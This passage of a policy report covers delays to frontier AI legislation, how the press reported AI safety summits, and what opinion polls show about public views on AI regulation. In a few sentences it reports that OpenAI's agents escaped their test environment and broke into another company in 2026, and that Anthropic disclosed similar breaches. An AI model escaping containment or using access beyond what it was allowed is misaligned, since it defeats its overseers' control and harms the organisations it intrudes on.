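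Companies do lobby, but the effect is hard to measure. Policy analysts at a Washington event in May 2026 said that major technology firms were increasingly pressing Congress for pre-emption. In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, a left-wing opinion article, Hansen blames the influence of American companies for the British government abandoning its election promise. He shows that policy moved in a direction the companies liked, but not that they caused it. The companies also disagree about which rules they want, and some support disclosure laws that their smaller competitors would find harder to meet.

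Changes of government have both helped and hindered legislation. The British election of 2024 led to a promise of a law, but Burnham, who became prime minister two years later, had given AI little attention. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him at first. Kyle, however, had missed his own deadline long before Burnham took over. Concern about investment and relations with Washington best explains Britain's original delay, and later changes of plan and leader prolonged it. In the United States, the dispute over state powers explains more of the delay than any doubt about the duties does.

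### The case for waiting

Delaying legislation can prevent a bad law. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, published a report on a future British AI bill, with contributions from academics and staff at several AI companies. Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* summarises the report's warning against inflexible regulation that does "too much, too soon". The report recommended strengthening existing regulators and keeping the AI Safety Institute as an independent scientific body without regulatory powers. Companies may be less willing to discuss problems openly with an institute that can punish them.

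A law written in 2023 would probably have defined dangerous models by the computation used to train them. By 2025 developers were also improving models by letting them compute for longer before answering, which a limit on training computation does not count. Belfield had warned in 2024 that his proposals depended on training computation remaining the main driver of progress. A parliament that writes the wrong measure into law may need years to change it, while companies spend money on compliance and the most dangerous models escape the rules.

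Lawyers raise a similar concern about an all-purpose British regulator. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, argue that a single body might lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI in both hospitals and law firms. They add that developers keep changing their systems after release, so approval of one version may soon mean little. These are good reasons to design a broad AI law carefully, but they have less force against the narrow law Labour promised, which would cover a few frontier developers.

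Critics of waiting argue that delay carries its own risks. Sobel, quoted in TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, a Turkish news report, said that a wait-and-see approach to such a fast-moving industry leads governments to notice growing risks too late. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, has warned that "wait and see" turns into "whack-a-mole", with ministers writing a separate rule after each scandal. British policy since the summer of 2026 has looked rather like this, with ministers trying to fit AI incidents into a cyber security bill designed for other purposes.

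Legislators can also make a law easier to correct. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, which would apply principles instead of detailed technical rules. The duties and restrictions in the June draft in Congress would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. A law that requires companies to publish a framework need not specify a particular test, so they can improve their methods without waiting for an amendment.

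Uncertainty is therefore a much stronger argument against some rules than others. Legislators who do not know which models are dangerous have reason to hesitate before banning one. But they also have reason to require incident reports and access for testers, because these would help a government find out which models are dangerous. Britain has tried to find out through voluntary access, which a foreign government was able to interrupt.

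## How the press reports summits

A minister who keeps delaying a frontier AI bill suffers politically only if voters notice, and hardly any voters read summit declarations. They learn about summits mostly from journalists, who have a few hours to turn several pages of diplomatic prose into a story.

### From the announcement to the headline

The host government usually gives reporters a story well before the summit. On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak warned in a London speech that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and announced the British safety institute. Officials later publish the declaration with a press release, which is shorter and sometimes makes stronger claims, as the British release on risk thresholds did at the Seoul summit. A reporter with an hour to file may well rely on the press release.

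Experts then react, also quickly. The New Zealand Science Media Centre published *Frontier AI*, a page of expert comments for journalists, on 1 November 2023 and updated it the next day, after the signing. A scientist who wants a week to study the text responds too late for the news coverage. Leaders and company executives provide names that readers recognise and something to photograph, which a declaration lacks.

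On the day the Bletchley summit opened, Jill Lawless of the Associated Press wrote about the venue's past as a wartime codebreaking centre, according to Coventry University's *Media contributions*, a record of its researchers' press appearances. That was a reasonable angle because the delegates were meeting behind closed doors.

*Framing* is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress. Reports on the same declaration could focus on catastrophe, jobs or rivalry with China. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) uses a fuller definition, in which a frame can also suggest who is responsible for a problem and what they should do about it. Strict rules look like a handicap when a journalist presents a summit as part of a race between countries, whereas a story about dangerous products makes a lack of rules look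 like negligence.

*Agenda-setting* is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. The idea goes back to a 1972 article by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the view that journalists have a good deal of influence over what people think about but less over what they conclude.

Both the amount of coverage and its angle matter for agenda-setting, and a summit probably gets most of its coverage within a few days. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research showing that news about generative AI spikes around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* compares AI coverage to a shockwave that follows each announcement. Summit promises fall due much later. Companies had nine months after Seoul to publish their safety frameworks,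 and by the deadline reporters were covering the next summit.

### Who speaks in AI news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) describes eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* gives the main numbers. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and other initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. The researchers concluded that such coverage made AI look like a private commercial matter and played down what governments could do about it.

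Later studies support the finding about sources better than the impression of uncritical enthusiasm. Zai and colleagues examined 1,588 articles from November 2020 to November 2022, the two years before ChatGPT's release. The articles came from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven trained coders recorded every frame in each article and who had voiced it. Journalists supplied 62.6% of the frames, people from business 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Excluding the journalists' frames, people from business supplied about 36% of the rest, scientists 31% and politicians 9%.

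Zai and colleagues also ran an automated analysis, in which politicians ranked first, at 32.8%. The software counted named people and organisations each time they were the subject of a sentence, so it included ministers whom journalists discussed but did not quote. Politicians therefore seem to appear in AI news far more often than they get to interpret it. Progress was the most common frame in both the manual count (35.5%) and the automated one (29.6%), and ethics was the least common in both. No AI summit took place in the two years studied, and politicians probably have a larger say in reports about summits, because governments organise them.

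Other researchers found a more cautious press. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022. The articles mostly covered everyday uses and current effects rather than grand predictions. Their tone was more positive when only the people who made or sold an AI tool discussed it. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023 also found critical reporting, but reporters treated the spread of AI as inevitable. Readers who think nobody can stop or redirect a technology have little reason to ask for a law about it. João Magalhães, who co-wrote the study, argues that treating AI as inevitable served the large technology companies even though the reporting was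 critical.

The disagreement is partly about which newspapers and years to count. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage evaluated AI positively and framed it in economic terms. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen concludes from the research that industry sources still tend to lead the coverage. He also co-wrote the 2018 study, so his conclusion is not independent of it, though the counts by Zai and colleagues also support his view.

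### Which risks reach readers

The release of ChatGPT changed both the amount and the tone of AI news. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the release on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose more than sixfold, from 132 articles to 842. The tenfold rise given in their abstract does not match these counts. They also used software to find sentences mentioning AI that contained language about danger, such as words for warning, risk or harm. The share of articles with such language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

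Two people also read a sample of 400 of these sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Some of the rise came from specific worries such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, about a week before Sunak announced his summit, so the summit cannot have caused the press's growing worry.

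*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares the harms that journalists wrote about in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The researchers searched for articles by keyword and kept those they could read without a subscription. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarised every negative effect of AI in each article and assigned it to one of seven categories of risk. It found at least one negative effect in 12,385 articles, about 40% of those retrieved. The table gives the share of these articles, by country, that dealt with each of four categories. An article can count in more than one column.

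| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |

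Coverage of the failures and limitations of AI systems, the category closest to the Bletchley agenda, was most common in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). In the United States, this category included both stories in left-leaning outlets about how easily people could get round ChatGPT's safeguards and stories in right-leaning outlets about extinction and loss of control. A legislator who hears that voters worry about "AI safety" would need to know which kind they had read.

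The classification was fairly reliable. On a test sample, GPT-4o scored 0.90 against the researchers' own labels, where 1 would be perfect. The choice of articles is a bigger limitation, because almost two thirds came from the United States and all were in English. The Indian figures therefore leave out the Hindi press.

### Bletchley and the Musk interview

The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights, fairness, bias and privacy before frontier models and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Many reports led with the warning and the list of signatories, especially the presence of both the United States and China. The Science Media Centre's summary also began with who had signed. The American and Chinese signatures were news because the two governments rarely endorse the same text on technology. The signatories' promise to develop national policies was much harder to turn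 into a story, although it was the part that could lead to a law.

The agreement on government testing of models, reached on the summit's second day, was arguably the week's most concrete result. That evening Sunak interviewed Musk for about 50 minutes before an invited audience in London. Journalists could watch but not ask questions. Musk predicted that eventually nobody would need a job, because AI would be able to do everything. This prediction was easier to report than a testing agreement with no published procedures, and Musk had already featured in one in eight British articles about AI five years earlier.

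Nobody seems to have measured how much press coverage the interview took from the agreement. The interview may also have brought AI to the attention of people who would otherwise have ignored the summit, and Musk discussed safety in it, including Sunak's decision to invite China. But jobs were marginal to the summit, and the line about them gave people no particular reason to ask an MP for tests of frontier models.

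### Distant and present harms

Critics of the Bletchley summit thought that its organisers and the press were worrying about the wrong dangers. The dispute dated back several months. As Bruinsma and colleagues recount, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in developing large language models, and much of the coverage that followed was about human extinction. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied that people should deal with harms that were already happening. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained to Sunak that it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a similar point in London on the opening day, when she asked whether it is not existential for an elderly man if he loses his health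 cover because of a faulty algorithm.

The critics argue partly that legislators and newspapers have limited attention, so a story about extinction may take the place of one about a biased hiring system. Talk of future catastrophe can also suit AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from what they do now. People who worry about severe future risks reply that governments have to prepare for them before they arrive, as they do for pandemics, and that a government can test frontier models and enforce discrimination law at the same time.

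Both sides could be right about policy, but researchers can check the claim that distant risks crowd out present ones in the press. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, extended their work to 16,312 articles about negative effects of AI from 27 countries. Half of the articles (50.6%) dealt with societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and about a third (32.9%) with legal risks such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only 7.24% dealt with existential risks, though the share in Europe was 9%. GPT-4o was much less reliable with this larger set of categories, scoring 0.60, but even with a large error, existential risks would have received far less coverage than societal or legal ones.

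The Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues found a similar pattern in opinion articles. They searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three readers with doctorates in different fields divided the articles among themselves and classified each one. Short-term risks were central to 31 articles and long-term or existential risks to 11, while the other 32 did not centre on risk. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 and politicians 14, and none of the politicians' articles was about long-term risk. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, including one whose title says that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, and her colleagues classified both.

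Over the longer run, distant risks have not dominated the news. But these figures are totals for long periods, and the balance may have been different in the week of a summit on frontier risk. They also give a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a short item on an inside page. Distant and present harms have also become harder to tell apart. In 2023 most people would have called AI agents escaping their test environment a distant risk, but OpenAI's agents escaped theirs in July 2026.

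### Investment pledges in New Delhi

The New Delhi summit gave journalists a different kind of story, with the Indian conglomerates Adani and Reliance each announcing plans to invest roughly $100 billion in AI infrastructure over several years. Foreign technology companies also announced projects. Reporters also paid a lot of attention to a moment when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, standing side by side, did not join hands as the others on stage did.

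The host's timing encouraged this. The IT minister held back the declaration while he collected signatures, so reporters had investment figures and a country count before they had a text. The figures also deserved coverage, because a data centre can affect jobs, electricity and water in an Indian state far more directly than a declaration that imposes no duties. But investment pledges are also voluntary, and readers need to know who will pay, by when, and whether the company had already planned to spend the money.

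The general studies of AI news contain no separate figures for summits, and a count of coverage for the whole series is hard to find. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, studies 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. That period includes the Paris summit, so researchers could use data like this to isolate coverage from the week of a summit. The six reports in the table are only illustrations. They are not a random sample, and the outlets have different readers.

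| Summit | Outlet | What the report stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Associated Press | The venue's wartime history |
| Seoul | Computer Weekly | Voluntary safety commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris | TechCentral.ie | More than 60 signatory countries |
| New Delhi | eNCA | A delay to increase the number of signatories |
| New Delhi | Free Malaysia Today | A call for secure, trustworthy and robust AI |
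| New Delhi | Fortune | Large investments and few binding commitments |

Computer Weekly, a publication for IT workers, came closest to telling readers what companies had promised to do. Fortune's contrast was also useful because it showed what the summit had not produced. The Free Malaysia Today headline has a problem that Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, sees in AI coverage generally. *The AI stories we tell* (2026) reports her criticism of "AI" as a catch-all term that leaves the particular technology unclear. The declaration's drafters share the blame for the headline, since they left out the word "frontier".

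### From coverage to opinion

Researchers who count articles can show which topics and sources dominate. Any conclusion about whether the coverage changed people's minds is an inference, and usually a weaker one. Ryazanov and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim about ChatGPT and the language of the news, let alone about readers. A poll taken around the Bletchley summit cannot show whether coverage changed opinion either, because people had also spent a year using chatbots and hearing about them from friends.

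There is some evidence that media framing influences public opinion of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that European surveys link differences in media framing to differences in how people see AI. This link could arise because framing shapes opinion, because editors give readers what they already believe, or because national experience with technology shapes both. Vicsek and colleagues add that people rarely just adopt a frame from the news, and that their education, values and experience affect how they interpret it.

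There is better evidence for agenda-setting, but it comes from issues other than AI. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish research which found that issues came to seem more important to the public over time when the traditional news media covered them more. The researchers found no such effect for issues that received little coverage. If the same holds for AI, a few days of summit news would do little to make it seem more important to voters, while the long rise in coverage after ChatGPT could have done much more.

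Coverage can also affect legislation without changing public opinion, for example when a minister reacts to a critical front page. Vicsek and colleagues note that reporting, especially in elite newspapers, can shape policymakers' reasoning, and that governments and companies in turn influence what journalists write.

Researchers could test the effect of summit coverage more directly by interviewing the same people before and after a summit and recording what they had read about it. They could also randomly assign participants to read different reports of the same declaration, so that the results don't just reflect interested people reading more. The Geneva summit in June 2027 would be convenient because its dates are already public.

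## What the public knows about frontier AI and what it wants

Legislators usually look at opinion polls to learn what voters think of AI. In September 2026, 86% of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This figure does not show whether those people know what a frontier model is, or whether they would blame a legislator who did nothing. A legislator who treats it as a mandate for a law on frontier AI may therefore be reading too much into it.

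### Four things a poll can measure

Awareness is whether someone has heard of a thing, and knowledge is how much they correctly understand about it. An attitude is what they think of it or want done about it, and salience is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. Someone can have a firm attitude about AI while knowing little about it, or know a lot about AI and vote entirely on the cost of housing.

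| | Typical question | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Have you heard of AI? | Someone who has heard of AI may never have heard of frontier models or a summit |
| Knowledge | How much do you know about AI? | People report their confidence, which can grow without their knowledge |
| Attitude | Do you agree that experts should test powerful AI? | People may agree out of politeness, or form an opinion on the spot |
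| Salience | Which two issues matter most to you? | Someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "jobs" |

Attitude questions need the most care. When a pollster reads out a sensible statement and asks whether people agree, agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection, and respondents haven't heard the opposing argument. Many will also be considering the subject for the first time, so their answers can be sincere and still change if the next pollster words the question differently.

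### The public before Bletchley

Six weeks before the Bletchley summit, almost everyone in Britain had heard of AI, but few felt they knew much about it. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) surveyed 5,098 people aged 16 and over. Only 2% had not heard of AI, and 13% had heard of it but said they knew nothing about it. Most (59%) said they knew a little, 21% a fair amount and 4% a lot.

Savanta, another polling firm, got a similar result when it surveyed 2,060 people shortly before the summit. PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* reports that 26% said they knew what AI was and felt confident explaining it to someone else. Another 65% said they knew but could not confidently explain it.

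In the same Savanta poll, 76% thought it important that the UK host the summit and 15% did not. These figures measure approval of an event that the pollster had just mentioned, and PoliticsHome does not report how many people had already heard of it. Approval also did not mean agreement with the summit's purpose, since only 18% wanted the government to concentrate more on AI's risks than on its opportunities, while 25% preferred the reverse and 46% wanted equal attention to both. From a list of possible harms, people worried most about crime and online safety (73%) and jobs (70%), neither of which was the summit's main subject.

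The British government had commissioned its own survey from the firm Deltapoll, which interviewed about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries in October 2023. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023) reports that a majority in every country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. Support for testing by a government-backed safety institute was lower, ranging from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy, with the UK at 62%. This suggests that some people wanted the tests but didn't want the government to run them, though the two questions also differed in other ways. The government published the survey the day after Rishi Sunak announced a government-backed safety institute.

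Deltapoll also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. At least 47% of Germans neither agreed nor disagreed, or gave no opinion, which is more than the share who agreed.

A person can reasonably want governments to prioritize guarding against a disaster without expecting it to happen. Ipsos found that 19% of people in the UK thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction, while 54% thought it was unlikely.

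### Confidence without knowledge

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Researchers led from Rutgers University tested such claims with a quiz and got discouraging results.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults. In the survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether each of twelve statements about AI was accurate, and their average score was 48%. Random guessing would average 50%, although the comparison is unfair if respondents could also answer that they did not know.

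Among people who use a chatbot every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%, one point above that of the public as a whole. Daily use seems to make people feel informed without teaching them much, though confident people may be more willing to use a chatbot. The respondents had signed up for online surveys and were not randomly selected, so the exact percentages are less certain than the gap between confidence and score.

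Neither the quiz nor the self-ratings measure knowledge of frontier AI specifically. People who use a chatbot learn what it does with an email or a recipe, but not how the developer tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, or that the company has published a safety framework. Wang and colleagues found that the companies have done little to teach users about these things.

### What people want now

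In Britain, support for regulation has grown since Bletchley. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that 72% of the public said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in their previous survey. The question asked only how people would feel and didn't mention any drawbacks of regulation, but the ten-point rise is harder to dismiss than a single high figure.

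American pollsters have produced far more data. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 77% of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When asked to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, 80% put protecting the public first and 19% chose innovation.

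Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In late September, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. The centre published the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The table compares them with two earlier polls, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

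| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | 6 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 6% | Not reported |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC (Labow), September 2026 | 64% | A quarter | 8% | Not reported |

The Associated Press's own story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, gives 27% for "about right", while Labow gives a quarter. The difference is probably due to rounding.

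In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents were not sure about the pace of AI. Almost the same share as in the other two polls said it was too fast, but fewer said it was about right or too slow. Some people who approve of the current pace may therefore have no real opinion about it, and the view that AI is moving too fast looks firmer. This reading is plausible but not established, because the polls also differ in date and wording (Fox News asked about the use of AI, not its development).

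Almost all the polls from 2026 come from the United States and Britain. One exception is a Russian survey of 1,800 adults, which the polling group Russian Field and the science website Naked Science ran online in early November. It asked whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% thought them definitely justified, 41% probably justified and 31% exaggerated. (The newspaper gives the total for "justified" as over 60%, but its figures add up to 59%.) This majority is more convincing than a similar one from an agree-disagree question would be, because the question offered both sides.

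Among Russians, 68% of those over 60 thought the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. American polls conflict on whether older or younger people worry more about the pace of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Fox News found in January that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too fast. Gallup found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 believe AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults.

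Yet young Americans are less eager than older ones for AI regulation. Fox News found that 69% of voters under 30 called it urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. People can dislike a technology without wanting the government to regulate it, so legislators who infer one attitude from the other could misjudge young voters.

### How much depends on the question

Polls on AI regulation show majorities of very different sizes. The largest is from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation, includes the result in its compilation *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026). The 97% figure is almost useless to a legislator, because even someone who opposes any new AI law could agree that companies should obey existing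 laws.

In the same survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This question is better because it mentions a drawback. The Rutgers researchers asked a fairer question by offering an attractive alternative to strict rules, minimal regulation to promote innovation. A majority of 59% still supported strict regulation, while 25% preferred the minimum, but that majority is much smaller than 97%.

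Leaving out a middle option can also change a poll's results. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% said it does more harm and 9% more good. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about AI's effect on people's daily lives and reported no middle answer. In that poll, 53% said more harm and 34% more good. A campaigner could use either poll to show that the public is pessimistic, but a company would much prefer to quote Quinnipiac's, because 34% sounds like a substantial group of optimists.

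More Americans support a temporary stop to AI development than a complete one. In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, very few thought AI should be stopped completely, and people preferred to slow it down (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Later that month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

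The two results are compatible. Stopping AI completely would mean giving up the medical discoveries that many respondents hope for. A halt until the most powerful systems have been evaluated is temporary, affects only a few companies, and resembles what those companies promised in Seoul. A legislator who cites public opposition to a complete stop as an argument against such a halt would be misusing the poll.

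Polling questions about China show a conflict between two things people want. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, voters preferred, by about four to one, careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. But CBS News reports that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China does. Many people apparently want American companies to slow down and still stay ahead of Chinese companies, which is possible only if the Chinese companies also slow down or are already well behind.

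Opinions about who should regulate AI are weaker still. In the December poll by Fox News, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. In autumn 2026 the Harris Poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). This is probably because most people had no settled preference and an agency with members from both parties sounded better than anything on the earlier list, rather than because voters reached a consensus in ten months.

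A sponsor can choose favourable wording, so it matters who paid for a poll. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 YouGov poll in which 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates caution, commissioned that poll, but later polls by organisations with no such aim have found majorities nearly as large.

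### Regulation at home and agreement abroad

None of this shows that people want what governments negotiate at summits. Fox News asked the same voters in May 2026 whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. They split 51% to 49%, within the poll's three-point margin of error. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act independently.

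The totals alone show that between 26% and 49% of people called regulation urgent but preferred to act alone. The minimum is 26% because 77% called regulation urgent and only 51% favoured coordination. The maximum of 49% would require everyone who preferred to act alone to have also called regulation urgent. The table gives the possible range for each combination of answers.

| | Coordinate with other countries | Act independently | Total |
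|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation extremely or very urgent | 28–51% | 26–49% | 77% |
| Less urgent or no answer | 0–23% | 0–23% | 23% |
| Total | 51% | 49% | 100% |

Between a third and almost two thirds of the voters who call regulation urgent would rather the United States acted alone. An American politician who promises these voters a safety law is offering what they asked for, but many of them do not want an international agreement.

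The 51% who favour coordination have not endorsed a summit declaration either. They may have in mind a treaty with China, shared tests with allies, or nothing in particular. Some might reject a declaration because it imposes no duties, while a voter who wants the country to act independently could accept one for that same reason, since it leaves Congress free to do as it likes.

Many of these answers were probably improvised, since few people can have thought about the question. The two sides add up to 100%, so the published result shows no undecided voters. By contrast, when Ipsos asked people in the UK in 2023 whether governments working together were doing enough to regulate AI, 24% said they did not know.

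In that survey, 64% thought governments working together were doing too little, and 60% thought the same of the UK government. The British may be keener on international action than Americans are, but they did not have to choose between national and international action, and many must have given the same answer to both questions. The result suggests that people wanted more of both, so it does not support postponing a national law until other countries agree on principles, as Andy Burnham's government has done.

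### Worry and priority

In the Fox News poll, 40% of respondents called AI regulation extremely urgent. Two weeks later, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters for their top two issues, and only 6% named AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. A voter can call AI regulation extremely urgent and say the same about health care, prices and crime, so measuring salience requires a question that makes people choose between issues.

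In the same survey, voters who thought AI likely to drive humanity extinct seemed hardly more likely than others to treat it as a political priority. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen ranked AI as a top issue. The figures are rounded, so the small difference may mean nothing.

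Perhaps some of them gave that answer without much conviction, or were expressing general unease. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people understand social issues, has another explanation. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, an opinion article by a member of its staff in The Contrarian, describes two common ways of thinking about AI, as certain progress or as an unavoidable apocalypse. Both make the outcome look fixed and political action pointless.

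A Minnesota truck driver who feared for his job and thought of the film *Terminator* told the Associated Press something similar about AI, saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." But a sense of inevitability cannot explain everything. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and they would hardly ask for this if they all thought it impossible.

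Salience may also be higher than 6%, because people who worry about AI's effect on work might well name jobs or the economy as a top issue instead of AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026 found that 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Konduparty, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters, when asked to choose, lean towards economic disruption as a bigger worry than loss of human control. A candidate who talks about AI and jobs may therefore reach many more voters than one who talks about frontier safety.

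In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company and Anthropic disclosed similar breaches. Reuters/Ipsos found that fear of AI escaping human control was still about as common that October as in August 2025. It was already widespread in the August 2025 poll, when 67% of Americans agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences people could not ultimately control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

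People who already believed that AI might escape control had no need to change their answer when some AI agents escaped, and others may never have heard about the incidents. Opposite shifts in opinion can also leave the total steady. The Rutgers researchers found overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest almost unchanged at 46% between late 2024 and summer 2026, but confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

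The share of people who worry about AI has stayed flat, but more of them may have started to care about it when they vote. Rising anger could be a sign of this. The share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in 2026, according to Rutgers University. If politicians paid more attention to AI before the midterm elections, they were probably not responding to a sudden increase in the number of worried people. The Argument's survey took place before the summer's incidents, so a pollster would have to repeat its question with the same wording to find out whether AI had become more important to voters.

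### Whether the public knows enough to guide policy

People who think the public knows too little about frontier AI to guide policy can now cite considerable evidence. Americans do no better than chance on a quiz about AI, and which regulator they prefer depends on the options they are given. Rules for frontier AI depend on technical choices, such as how much computing power brings a model under the law. If legislators followed polls on these choices, the way the questions were written would shape the policy.

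The usual reply is that people can judge a policy's aims without knowing the technical means of achieving them. Airline passengers want someone other than the manufacturer to check the aircraft, though few could describe how to test an engine. Similarly, voters can decide that an AI company should not be the only judge of its own product. Technical experts can estimate the chance that a model will cause a disaster, but they cannot determine from their expertise how large a chance everyone else should have to accept.

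The polls support this reply better than one might expect, because people's answers about aims are fairly consistent. The Rutgers researchers asked about AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision on any of these without human supervision. But 34% would let it assist with hiring and 26% with parole, so they were not simply rejecting the technology. Democrats and Republicans had swapped places on confidence in AI, yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation, which suggests they were not only following their party's mood, since they would then presumably have swapped places on regulation too.

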